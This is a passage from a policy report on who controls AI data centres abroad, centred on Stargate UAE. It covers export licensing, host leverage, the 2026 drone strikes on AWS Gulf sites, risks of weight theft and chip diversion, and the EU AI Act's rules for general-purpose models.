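| Other companies operating in their own country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

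American companies ran less than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the total investment value and more than half of the value of projects reported as AI. Chinese companies' projects were smaller, and most had no reported AI use. In 26 countries, all the investment with a known operator was in projects run by American companies. In eight others, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, it was all in projects run by Chinese companies. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia and Kenya, had both.

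The study's biggest weakness is that some investments have no identified operator. Among those with a known operator, the US share of value is 75%. Across all investments, it would be 48% if none of the unidentified operators were American and 84% if all of them were. The true figure is probably above 48%, since some planned sites will later get American operators. But searches of public sources may over-represent well-publicised American projects, and the study probably misses much of China's capacity, both of which would inflate the US share.

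Richardson and colleagues also put the foreign-operated share of value at about 53%, by adding the American and Chinese shares together. This figure is slightly too high because some of the Chinese companies' sites are in China, where those companies are not foreign.

Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements of 2025. Adding Stargate UAE alone, at its reported cost of $30 billion, would raise the American share of value from 48% to 52%. Investment is also a rough stand-in for compute, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

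The study then estimates how much of the world's compute the US government could reach through territory and nationality together. An industry estimate puts 54% of capacity in the United States, and adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the total to 76%. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead gives 80%. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of where AI chips are gives a similar result. If 72% are in the United States, 10% are in China beyond the reach of American operators, and American companies run 56% of the rest, the total is 82%. These figures measure how much compute the United States could make a legal claim to, but a claim to a site in Riyadh is much harder to enforce than one to a site in Texas.

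### Territory, cloud provider and chip supplier

A domestic operator removes one foreign claim to control but may still depend on foreign chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: territory, provider and chip supplier. They applied these levels to nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the global market and found that a country's sovereignty depends heavily on which level one measures.

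To pass the study's stricter test, a country must have AI data centres on its territory run by its own cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Most of the chips in the study came from Nvidia, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority of them. Richardson and colleagues similarly found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had chip information. If the test also required a domestic chip supplier, the European countries would probably fail too.

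The kind of control a government needs depends on what it is worried about. If it wants to keep tax records away from foreign courts, it should care most about the provider's nationality. If it fears losing service when an undersea cable breaks, local data centres may be enough, whoever runs them. Neither a domestic provider nor local data centres would help much against a long American embargo without another source of chips.

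Companies market products for several of these needs as sovereign. Stanford HAI, a research institute, found that offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase domestic control over infrastructure, data or models, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies. Through its programme for such projects, OpenAI promises to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". The programme's first partnership was Stargate UAE.

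### Who holds each layer of Stargate UAE

The Oxford scheme works best for a cloud company that owns and runs its own data centres. Stargate UAE divides those roles. G42 is the builder, and OpenAI and Oracle are the operators, according to the partners' joint announcement, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank Group, 2025).

| Layer | Holder | Government with the stronger hold |
|---|---|---|
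| Land | Emirati authorities decide where the campus stands | Emirates |
| Power | State-controlled utilities, with nuclear, solar and gas plants | Emirates |
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | Emirates |
| Chips | Probably G42, though Oracle may own some | Emirates, for any that G42 owns |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Tenancy | OpenAI | United States |
| Supply | Nvidia for AI systems, Cisco for networks | United States |
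| Export permission | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | United States |

Ownership of the chips is least certain. Epoch AI notes that the reported quota of 100,000 chips a year could belong to G42, Oracle or both. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

The political agreement included American operation of the campus. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus's compute was reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Washington would authorise foreign sites with advanced chips only if they used operators and cloud companies it had approved, as The National (2025) reported. The July 2026 rule does not repeat this condition for G42, which can now import chips for its own use. The partners' contracts, which are not public,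 may therefore be what keeps OpenAI and Oracle in charge of the machines.

BIS also limits what G42 can do with chips it already owns. A transfer within the Emirates needs a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on the approved list. For example, G42 could move chips to a government ministry or to Microsoft without a licence, but would need one to move them to an unlisted Emirati bank. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that a company can apply to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days.

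American officials may also be able to see how G42's machines are used. Under G42's Regulated Technology Environment, Emirati buyers accept regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes another system, the Common Operating Picture, which tracks every workload on a cluster and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. G42 is piloting it, though in April 2026 the US State Department still described G42 and its partners as "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

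If it works as the embassy describes, this system would help US officials detect a breach quickly. The description doesn't suggest they could use it to switch the chips off, but evidence of misuse would give BIS a strong reason to refuse the next shipment.

### If Washington stops new licences

If the US government decided that G42 should get no more chips, BIS could remove G42 from the approved list at once, because the agency can change this rule without a public consultation. Nvidia would then have to stop deliveries to G42, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running.

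OpenAI and Oracle could also keep importing chips, because BIS approved them separately and without an end date. A ban aimed at G42 would therefore leave the site open. To close it quickly, Washington would have to order the operators to leave, probably through sanctions. OpenAI and Oracle could then remove their models and software and shut down the cluster within hours. G42 would still have the buildings and any chips it owned, and could try to run them with Core42, its cloud subsidiary.

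Within months, the lack of new chips would start to affect construction plans. The first phase accounts for only an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for the full gigawatt, so the rest depends on future shipments. Oracle or OpenAI could buy those chips instead of G42, in which case the full gigawatt would still get built, but G42 would own less of it and earn less. Missing spare parts would matter less at first. If one chip in twenty failed each year and G42 could not replace any, about 90% would still work after two years.

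A complete ban would push the site off the frontier over a chip generation, or roughly two years. If the size of the largest single data centre kept doubling every seven months, a site that received no new chips for 21 months would fall to an eighth of its original size relative to the largest. It could still run useful models for Emirati ministries and companies, although G42 would need to find software support and choose models it could run without OpenAI.

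The threat has already influenced G42. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relays a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Either could help G42 keep its access to chips after its approval expires in April 2027. G42 declined to comment. Leber and colleagues also mention a reported Emirati promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

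BIS can change the rules for American companies too, so TNW goes too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a temporary licence into a property right. A sale to an American owner would probably still make access more secure, but the Emirates would give up much of the control that comes from owning the chips and buildings. The US government could then claim jurisdiction over the owner, as well as the operators, on the basis of nationality. Abu Dhabi would keep the land, the power supply and its authority as host.

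### If Abu Dhabi cuts the power or demands priority

The Emirati government can stop the site faster than Washington can, by disconnecting it from the grid. Every chip would stop once backup power ran out. OpenAI would lose any training progress since the last saved copy and would have to send users' requests to other data centres. Users might notice slower service or lower usage limits, but OpenAI would still have its models because it keeps copies elsewhere.

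The effect depends on how much of OpenAI's compute is in Abu Dhabi. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, in line with chip sales, the first phase would be about 6% of the total at the end of 2026. The full gigawatt would be about 7% at the end of 2028, when it might realistically be complete. Losing that much without warning would disrupt research and service, but OpenAI could survive it. The share would be larger if the gigawatt opened earlier or OpenAI's compute grew more slowly.

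A power cut would hurt G42 too. At Epoch AI's standard cost, the servers and networks for 200 MW are worth about $5.2 billion. Over a five-year life, they lose about $2.8 million of value a day, whether or not anyone uses them. If G42 owned the chips, the Emirati side would bear that loss and might lose the rent as well. The government would therefore need a strong reason to leave the site without power for months.

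The UAE would more plausibly demand priority use of the chips than a complete shutdown. It might want capacity for its hospitals during an emergency, or for its armed forces during a war. It can give G42 orders, but G42 cannot easily carry them out alone, because OpenAI and Oracle control which jobs run on the chips. The companies would probably agree to a modest request, because even if every resident used ChatGPT at the average rate, that would take only a tenth of the first phase's capacity.

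A demand for half the site, or for access to an unreleased model, would be much harder to meet. OpenAI would have commercial reasons to refuse, and the US government might order it to. The UAE could again threaten to cut off the power, or it could take over the building or stop equipment from leaving. Within months, G42 might bring in Core42 to run the chips. The UAE would then have real use of the hardware, but without OpenAI's models and perhaps without much help from Nvidia.

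Winning such a fight would hurt the host over a chip generation. The remaining four gigawatts of the campus need tenants, and other American companies would want protection against similar treatment. They could demand lower rent, insist on owning less equipment in the Emirates, or build elsewhere. BIS could also let G42's approval expire. Summer electricity shortages could still make some cuts hard to avoid, since the whole campus would use up to a quarter as much electricity as the country now consumes. Cuts made under a contract with agreed limits on power use would be much less damaging than cuts ordered unexpectedly.

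### If OpenAI leaves

OpenAI might leave because it found cheaper compute, ran short of money or decided that the region was too dangerous. It could stop using the site immediately, although it might still owe rent. Moving the models would be easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 13 minutes. Ten petabytes of training data would take around nine days at 100 gigabits per second.

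Replacing the chips would be the hard part. The first phase is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia B300s. At late October's market price of $7.72 per chip per hour, renting that many for a year would cost about $6.8 billion, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building the site. A long contract should cost much less per hour, but few suppliers would have so many chips available in one place. Having them in one place matters most for training, which Cruzes rates as less portable than inference because its chips have to stay closely synchronised. A training job can therefore move only to a site that already has enough power, cooling and network capacity.

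With a few months' notice, OpenAI could spread its inference across other data centres and delay some research. Moving a large training programme might have to wait until a new site opened. Leber and colleagues cite a model in which a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months to connect in the Emirates before the Iran war, and two years in the United States. OpenAI could therefore leave most easily if it already had spare capacity under construction elsewhere.

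G42 would have to find another customer. Oracle might stay and rent the machines to someone else. The approved list also includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, any of which could take over without a new chip licence. G42 could also use some of the capacity itself or give it to government agencies. Renting to a large Chinese developer would be much riskier because of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

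How easily G42 could replace OpenAI depends on the market. When chips are scarce, it could probably do so within months, perhaps at a higher rent. In a glut, it might have to accept a large discount while its chips lost value. After one generation of chips, the buildings, cooling systems and power connection would still be useful, but a new tenant would want newer chips. Someone would have to pay for those, and if G42 owned them, the US government would again have to allow the purchase.

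### How much leverage does a host have?

Foreign investors in mines and oil fields have long faced what the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". Before construction, a host government has to offer attractive terms. Afterwards, the investor cannot take the mine away, so the host can demand more tax or a larger share of the output.

Stargate UAE partly reverses this. G42 is paying for the buildings and probably the chips, which makes much of the unrecoverable investment Emirati. OpenAI could leave and take its most valuable property, the models, more easily than G42 could find another use for a gigawatt of computing. American companies have more to lose where they bring their own chips, as the reported quota allows for most of the supply. A company with 100 MW of its own servers in Abu Dhabi would have about $2.6 billion of equipment within the host's reach, but the host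 earns less from such a site.

Electricity gives the host more lasting leverage, because each new generation of chips needs it. A tenant that cannot get a large power connection at home will accept conditions it would otherwise refuse. Brookings warns that host states could gain structural leverage over American decisions if much of the US AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, and that relocation costs would make this hard to undo. It compares this to Taiwan's position in chipmaking, though it thinks data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated.

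The five gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned for the Emirates would not give Abu Dhabi anything like Taiwan's importance to the AI industry. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity worldwide by 2031, so all five would be little more than 1% of the total. That capacity could still matter a great deal to one company or during a shortage.

War has also weakened the Emirates' bargaining position. Leber and colleagues estimate that a data centre there would probably earn less than one in the United States if war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10% and required insurance costing 0.5% of the investment a year. The insurance alone would cost about $190 million a year for the full gigawatt. Tenants that can earn a better return by building at home have less reason to accept a host's demands.

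The Emirates has political leverage even without threatening to shut down data centres. It is an American military partner and a large investor, and Leber and colleagues expect the July 2026 rule to increase its influence on US AI policy. They also think a new administration or a change in regional relations could put the rule at risk. Malaysia and India have less such influence, but a host with many tenants can refuse to let one tenant expand without losing its whole data-centre industry. This limited threat is more credible than it would be at a site built around a single customer.

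Many governments may reasonably accept weak control in return for working machines. CSET argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Requiring a domestic operator is also risky, because an inexperienced company may struggle to keep a large cluster running. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious delays, cancellations or other setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied, with above-average rates in Malaysia, Nigeria and Kenya. They did not test whether domestic operators did worse than foreign ones.

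A host that wants dependable use of a data centre should bargain before construction starts, when the developer still needs its land and power. It could ask for a reserved share of the compute, a store of spare parts and the right to appoint another operator if the first leaves. The host's engineers would need enough training and access to take over. G42 could still seek such terms for the later phases of the campus, but it has already paid for the buildings for the first 200 MW and needs a tenant to fill them.

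## How exposed are frontier data centres abroad to attack, theft and diversion?

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, describes these as the first known deliberate wartime strikes on commercial data centres.

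### The strikes of March 2026

AWS first blamed falling "objects" for a fire at one of the Emirati sites and confirmed the drone strikes only on 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reports that AWS initially expected repairs to take at least a day, then warned of a "prolonged" recovery. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems ruined more equipment.

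AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. A customer with copies in several zones can normally lose one without losing service. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and one in Bahrain. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, two or more of the three would fail together in about one month out of 3,400. That estimate doesn't apply when an attacker targets several sites on the same day, because the failures are then not independent.

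The outages affected the ride-hailing company Careem, several payments firms and three large Emirati banks. Published accounts describe lost banking, storage and database services but do not mention damage to any large AI cluster.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date.

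Bahrain had suffered more than one attack by then. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* reported further disruption there later in March. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) wrote in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that CNBC could not verify this claim. The region's condition in September is consistent with heavy damage, but does not show which attack caused it.

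Iran gave different reasons for its attacks on AWS in Bahrain. In March the IRGC said it had chosen the site because AWS supported the US military there. AWS declined to comment, and a US Air Force contractor told reporters that sensitive government work stays in facilities on American soil, though some contractors' data may have been affected. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) accepts the military explanation and blames Washington for giving commercial sites a military use. But in July the IRGC presented its attack as retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) from Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet. The IRGC had also threatened the regional facilities of 18 American companies,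 including the bank JPMorgan. An American data centre in the Gulf would therefore still be at risk even if it turned away every military customer.

Emirati ownership may not protect a site either. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times reports that two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran attacked it during the war.

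### How builders, insurers and tenants responded

Emirati officials began to review their AI plans soon after the first attacks. Besides spreading the later phases of the campus across the country, they were considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, could be built inside mountains.

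Insurers reacted within days, and by 4 March political-risk underwriters had stopped taking on new business in key Gulf states, according to *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026). Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports prices given in early April by an executive at the insurance broker Aon. A policy for $100 million of damage had cost $250,000 a year before the war and now cost $5 million. The most that a developer could insure at a single site had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

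The lower limit on insurance cover matters more than the higher price. Epoch AI's standard costs put the first phase of Stargate UAE at about $7.6 billion. Its owners could have insured almost 40% of that against attack before the war, but just over 1% in April. G42 and the Emirati state most likely bear the remaining risk. The Aon figures date from a few days before a ceasefire on 8 April, so the limit may have risen since, although the fighting resumed in July. Insurance Business' *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes* gives a smaller price rise of four to six times "or more", and reports over 500 requests for new policies.

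Tenants have been cautious. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI was due to take all of Stargate UAE, which makes up 1 of the campus's 5 gigawatts, and told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress". Without a lease, it could probably withdraw at little cost, while G42 has already paid for buildings.

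Construction has slowed only a little. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports the completion of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. They were about three months late, and the war may not have been the cause. Humain's projects at Oxagon and in Riyadh went ahead during the war. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* finds that investment has continued but that negotiators now argue harder over force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after an event such as war. A longer delay would show first in the later phases, which have no buildings yet and need new tenants.

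### Physical attack

Large data centres are hard to hide or protect. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to their size and their dependence on exposed power and cooling equipment. Building underground only partly solves this, because the site still needs electricity from outside and has to release its heat.

Air defences help but let some weapons through. By 10 May the Emirates had intercepted more than 2,200 Iranian drones. If that was 99% of those within reach, about 23 got through. Brookings doubts that hardening data centres reliably protects them against repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on their power supply.

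The main advantage of a site in the United States is its distance from a hostile state, and drones launched from Iran cannot reach it. Johor and Visakhapatnam are also far from this war, so the Gulf's exposure is weak evidence of theirs. Within any one country, it would make sense to avoid building near a military base, although a base may also bring better air defence.

Spreading capacity over several sites limits what one strike can destroy, but it also makes training harder and gives the owner more buildings to guard and more staff to vet. Keeping copies of data in another country is a cheap way to protect it, as AWS's customers found, but chips can't be backed up. A developer that loses a cluster therefore needs free capacity somewhere else, and after a regional war many other customers would be looking for it at the same time.

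### Theft of model weights

There is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from a data centre abroad. The best-known leak began with legitimate access, when Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in 2023. Within days the weights were circulating online. Meta has since released the weights of several later models itself.

However, the lack of known thefts is weak reassurance, because the public would probably learn of a theft late, if at all. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that most AI companies do not have to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder had no connection to a foreign government.

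IAPS consulted 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the AI data centres now being built are not on course to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable. That seems right for threats that require people to enter the building, or that come from a host government that wants the model weights for itself. It is less convincing for network intrusions, where a careless operator in Texas may be an easier target than a careful one in Abu Dhabi. IAPS observes that foreign states often break into high-security government systems.

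The size of model weights helps defenders. A thief can memorise an algorithm, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte. A fast link could carry that in minutes, but if the operator capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the transfer would take almost 12 days, leaving much more time to detect it. Such a cap suits a research cluster better than a site that sends answers to millions of users. Developers can also encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in another country, so that anyone who seizes the disks cannot read the weights. Chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model, so encryption protects a site that has been shut down better than one in operation.

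No security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, and IAPS recommends creating one. Governments could then make compliance a condition of export licences, and insurers could ask for it. IAPS adds that security is cheaper to design in than to add later. It is too late to do that for the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus, but still possible for the other 4.8 GW.

### Staff, contractors and shared premises

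Many data centres rent space to several companies, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, estimate that colocation accounts for over 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They worry that a Chinese tenant may be inches away from an American developer's servers. Technicians on short contracts come and go, and landlords rarely tell tenants about each other. The danger is greatest in South-east Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same scarce space.

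Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman describe how spying could happen at a shared AI site but do not report a case of it. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that the US government closed in 2024. It was near a nuclear missile base, and officials feared surveillance of the base rather than of other tenants. The clearest known case of insider theft also comes from the United States. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's confidential files on AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms.

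Shah and Feldman may also overstate how often the most advanced training shares a building with other tenants. Frontier training clusters usually fill whole buildings for one tenant, as Colossus 1 does. The concern applies much more to inference, because one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model. A developer that rents a single rack in Kuala Lumpur to serve local customers may therefore be placing a complete copy of its weights there.

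A developer can reduce the risk by renting a whole building, asking who the neighbours are and screening everyone with access, including maintenance contractors. Shah and Feldman want US regulators to set minimum rules for access, staff and incoming hardware. Those rules would bind American sites directly, but for sites abroad the United States would have to rely on licence conditions or the tenants' own caution. American companies short of capacity have a reason to accept whatever space they can find.

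### Diversion of chips

Diversion means that chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a barred one. It is the best-documented risk to compute abroad. By the end of 2025, about 3% of all AI compute sold had been smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Prosecutors have brought several diversion cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the servers. The authorities said the servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia. Chips also leave the United States illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of them to China.

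Foreign sites differ from American ones mainly in who can enforce the rules. American agents can search a warehouse in Houston with a warrant, but in Johor they need Malaysian help. The risk of theft also depends on the hardware. Brookings notes that individual H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger processors are far harder to steal. A complete liquid-cooled Nvidia rack weighs more than a tonne and is useless without suitable power and plumbing.

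A large operating data centre is a poor source of smuggled chips, because its tenant would quickly notice any that went missing and an inspector can count the rest. Small buyers and resellers are harder to track, and licensing agencies know the least about them.

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could also show roughly where the chip is. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal travels from a server in Johor to a chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. CNAS recommends technical measures alongside stronger enforcement. But a location check does not reveal who is using the chip, so it would not detect a barred company renting it from abroad. Detecting that requires checks on customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to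 verify their foreign customers, but Shah and Feldman describe the effort as effectively dead.

### Which workloads, where, and on what conditions?

In August 2026 Brookings published a scoping paper on the risks of frontier data centres abroad, the first of a series due over the following nine months. It takes foreign sites as given and examines which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It sorts the risks into four groups: theft, sabotage and covert access; the host country's legal powers; the political leverage the host gains from dependence on it; and physical attack.

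Brookings intends to compare sites by the type of computing, the host's laws and security services, how closely the host's interests match those of the United States, and who owns and operates the machines. It will then examine which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy can fix. Physical attack is a different kind of risk, because a host can promise in a treaty not to seize a data centre but cannot guarantee that it will stop a third country's missiles.

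The paper gives no probabilities and does not yet rank the risks. It also received funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which is relevant to its policy recommendations because Google is building an AI hub in India. Its question is still more useful than a general ruling for or against foreign sites, because Abu Dhabi, Johor and Visakhapatnam have different weaknesses. Abu Dhabi has the greatest known exposure to missiles. Johor has both American and Chinese tenants, and a greater problem with diversion.

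### The case for building abroad anyway

CNAS argued in July 2025 that the United States should help build secure data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In its view, American-supplied sites crowd out Chinese technology and draw undecided countries closer to Washington. Security is also part of the argument, because Washington can attach audits and access rules only to chips it agrees to supply. Despite their worries, Shah and Feldman also want the United States to support secure hubs abroad so that allies have an alternative to Chinese providers.

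CNAS wrote before the strikes, and the safeguards it proposed are better at preventing theft and diversion than at protecting data centres in a war. Gulf governments might answer that attacks on American infrastructure give Washington a stronger reason to defend them. Brookings considers that a drawback, because the United States could end up with new security commitments to protect data centres.

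Data centres in the United States face their own risks, including severe weather. Rosanes reports that Howden compared their locations with ten years of weather records and found that just 20 places accounted for around 80% of the data-centre floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hailstorms. Data centres in those places earn roughly $16 billion a year. Of the capacity under construction in 2026, 64% is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, and many of the new locations are in the stormier interior.

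This is a fair reason not to treat home as safe, but the risk is not equivalent to war. An attacker can deliberately target two zones that back each other up, while a tornado would hit both only by chance, and insurers still cover storms. The better argument for some foreign capacity is that a developer can move its work there if its domestic sites fail. AWS's Gulf customers recovered because the company had regions in other parts of the world. An American company with all its compute in one country would lack that protection in a national emergency.

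### Inference sites and sites with unreleased models

The damage from an attack or a theft depends on what the chips are running. Applied to three kinds of work, the Brookings question might get these answers:

| Work at the site | If the site is destroyed | If someone copies the weights | Reasonable conditions abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model | Users move to another site | Nothing secret is lost | Ordinary commercial security and backups |
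| Running a released model with secret weights | Users move, perhaps with slower service | The thief gets a current product and can remove its safeguards | A trusted operator, vetted staff, no shared halls and encrypted storage |
| Training or testing an unreleased model | Research stops until a comparable cluster is free | The thief may catch up with the developer before the model is even public | Protection against the most capable states, and low exposure to war |

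An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a released one, which loses value as newer models appear. The site that holds an unreleased model often also holds the training code and experimental results. The developer may not yet know what the model can do, or have finished the safeguards against misuse. CNAS draws roughly the same distinction when it separates frontier training from other work.

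The distinction between training and inference is becoming difficult to apply to a whole data centre. Brookings puts inference for research in the same risk category as training, with good reason. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. The attempts are inference, and a distant site can run them, but only with an up-to-date copy of the unreleased weights. The chips planned for Abu Dhabi could do this work or answer ChatGPT users, and could switch between the two in an afternoon. A restriction on unreleased models would therefore have to cover the weights that OpenAI sends to the site, and someone would have to check them.

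## Does building compute give a state more influence over AI than regulating it?

A government can try to influence AI without owning or hosting chips by regulating the companies that sell models to its citizens. The European Union (EU) took a governance-first approach, making binding AI rules before it planned very large computing sites. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia took an investment-first approach, buying chips and courting foreign developers before they had a general AI law. So far, rules have given the EU more say over the models on its market, and early spending has helped the Gulf states get chips. Neither approach has given a government much say over how foreign developers build frontier models.

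### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* lists the basic duties as documentation, copyright compliance and openness about training data. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The 2023 Emirati model Falcon 180B was well below that threshold.

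The EU AI Act affects companies abroad because they want access to the European market. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the rules cover companies outside the EU that supply AI there. A developer that offers a model in the EU therefore has the same duties whether it trained the model in Texas, Abu Dhabi or Paris.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order changes and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. According to Yicai, the AI Office can also order a model off the European market, which could cost the company far more.

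In July 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The amendment also bans using AI to make child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people without their consent, and gives the AI Office authority over more products. The delay does not affect the office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out when the amendment was still a proposal, so the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI took effect on time.

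### Europe's share of compute and its planned gigafactories

The EU hosted less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe 2031 estimates the whole continent's share at about 5% and projects that it will rise to 8% in 2028, then fall to just over 5% in 2031. The existing and announced sites it lists total around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, more than a third of it in France. The current 5% may be too high, because Europe 2031 also puts world capacity at 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would make 2 gigawatts only 3% of the total by the end of the year.

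The EU's response is the AI gigafactory, a very large computing site with public backing. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion programme, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. Much of the public money is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) finds a firm EU commitment of only about €1 billion, which member states should match. Anything more from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which member states have not agreed. The public contribution is a promise to buy computing time.

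Reports differ on how many chips each site will have. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gives at least 100,000 for each, while Open Future gives 75,000 for four sites and 100,000 for three. The official notice, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), asks for three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI sites have now. Agence Europe puts the current number at 25,000, so the notice would mean 75,000 to 100,000, which supports Open Future's figures.

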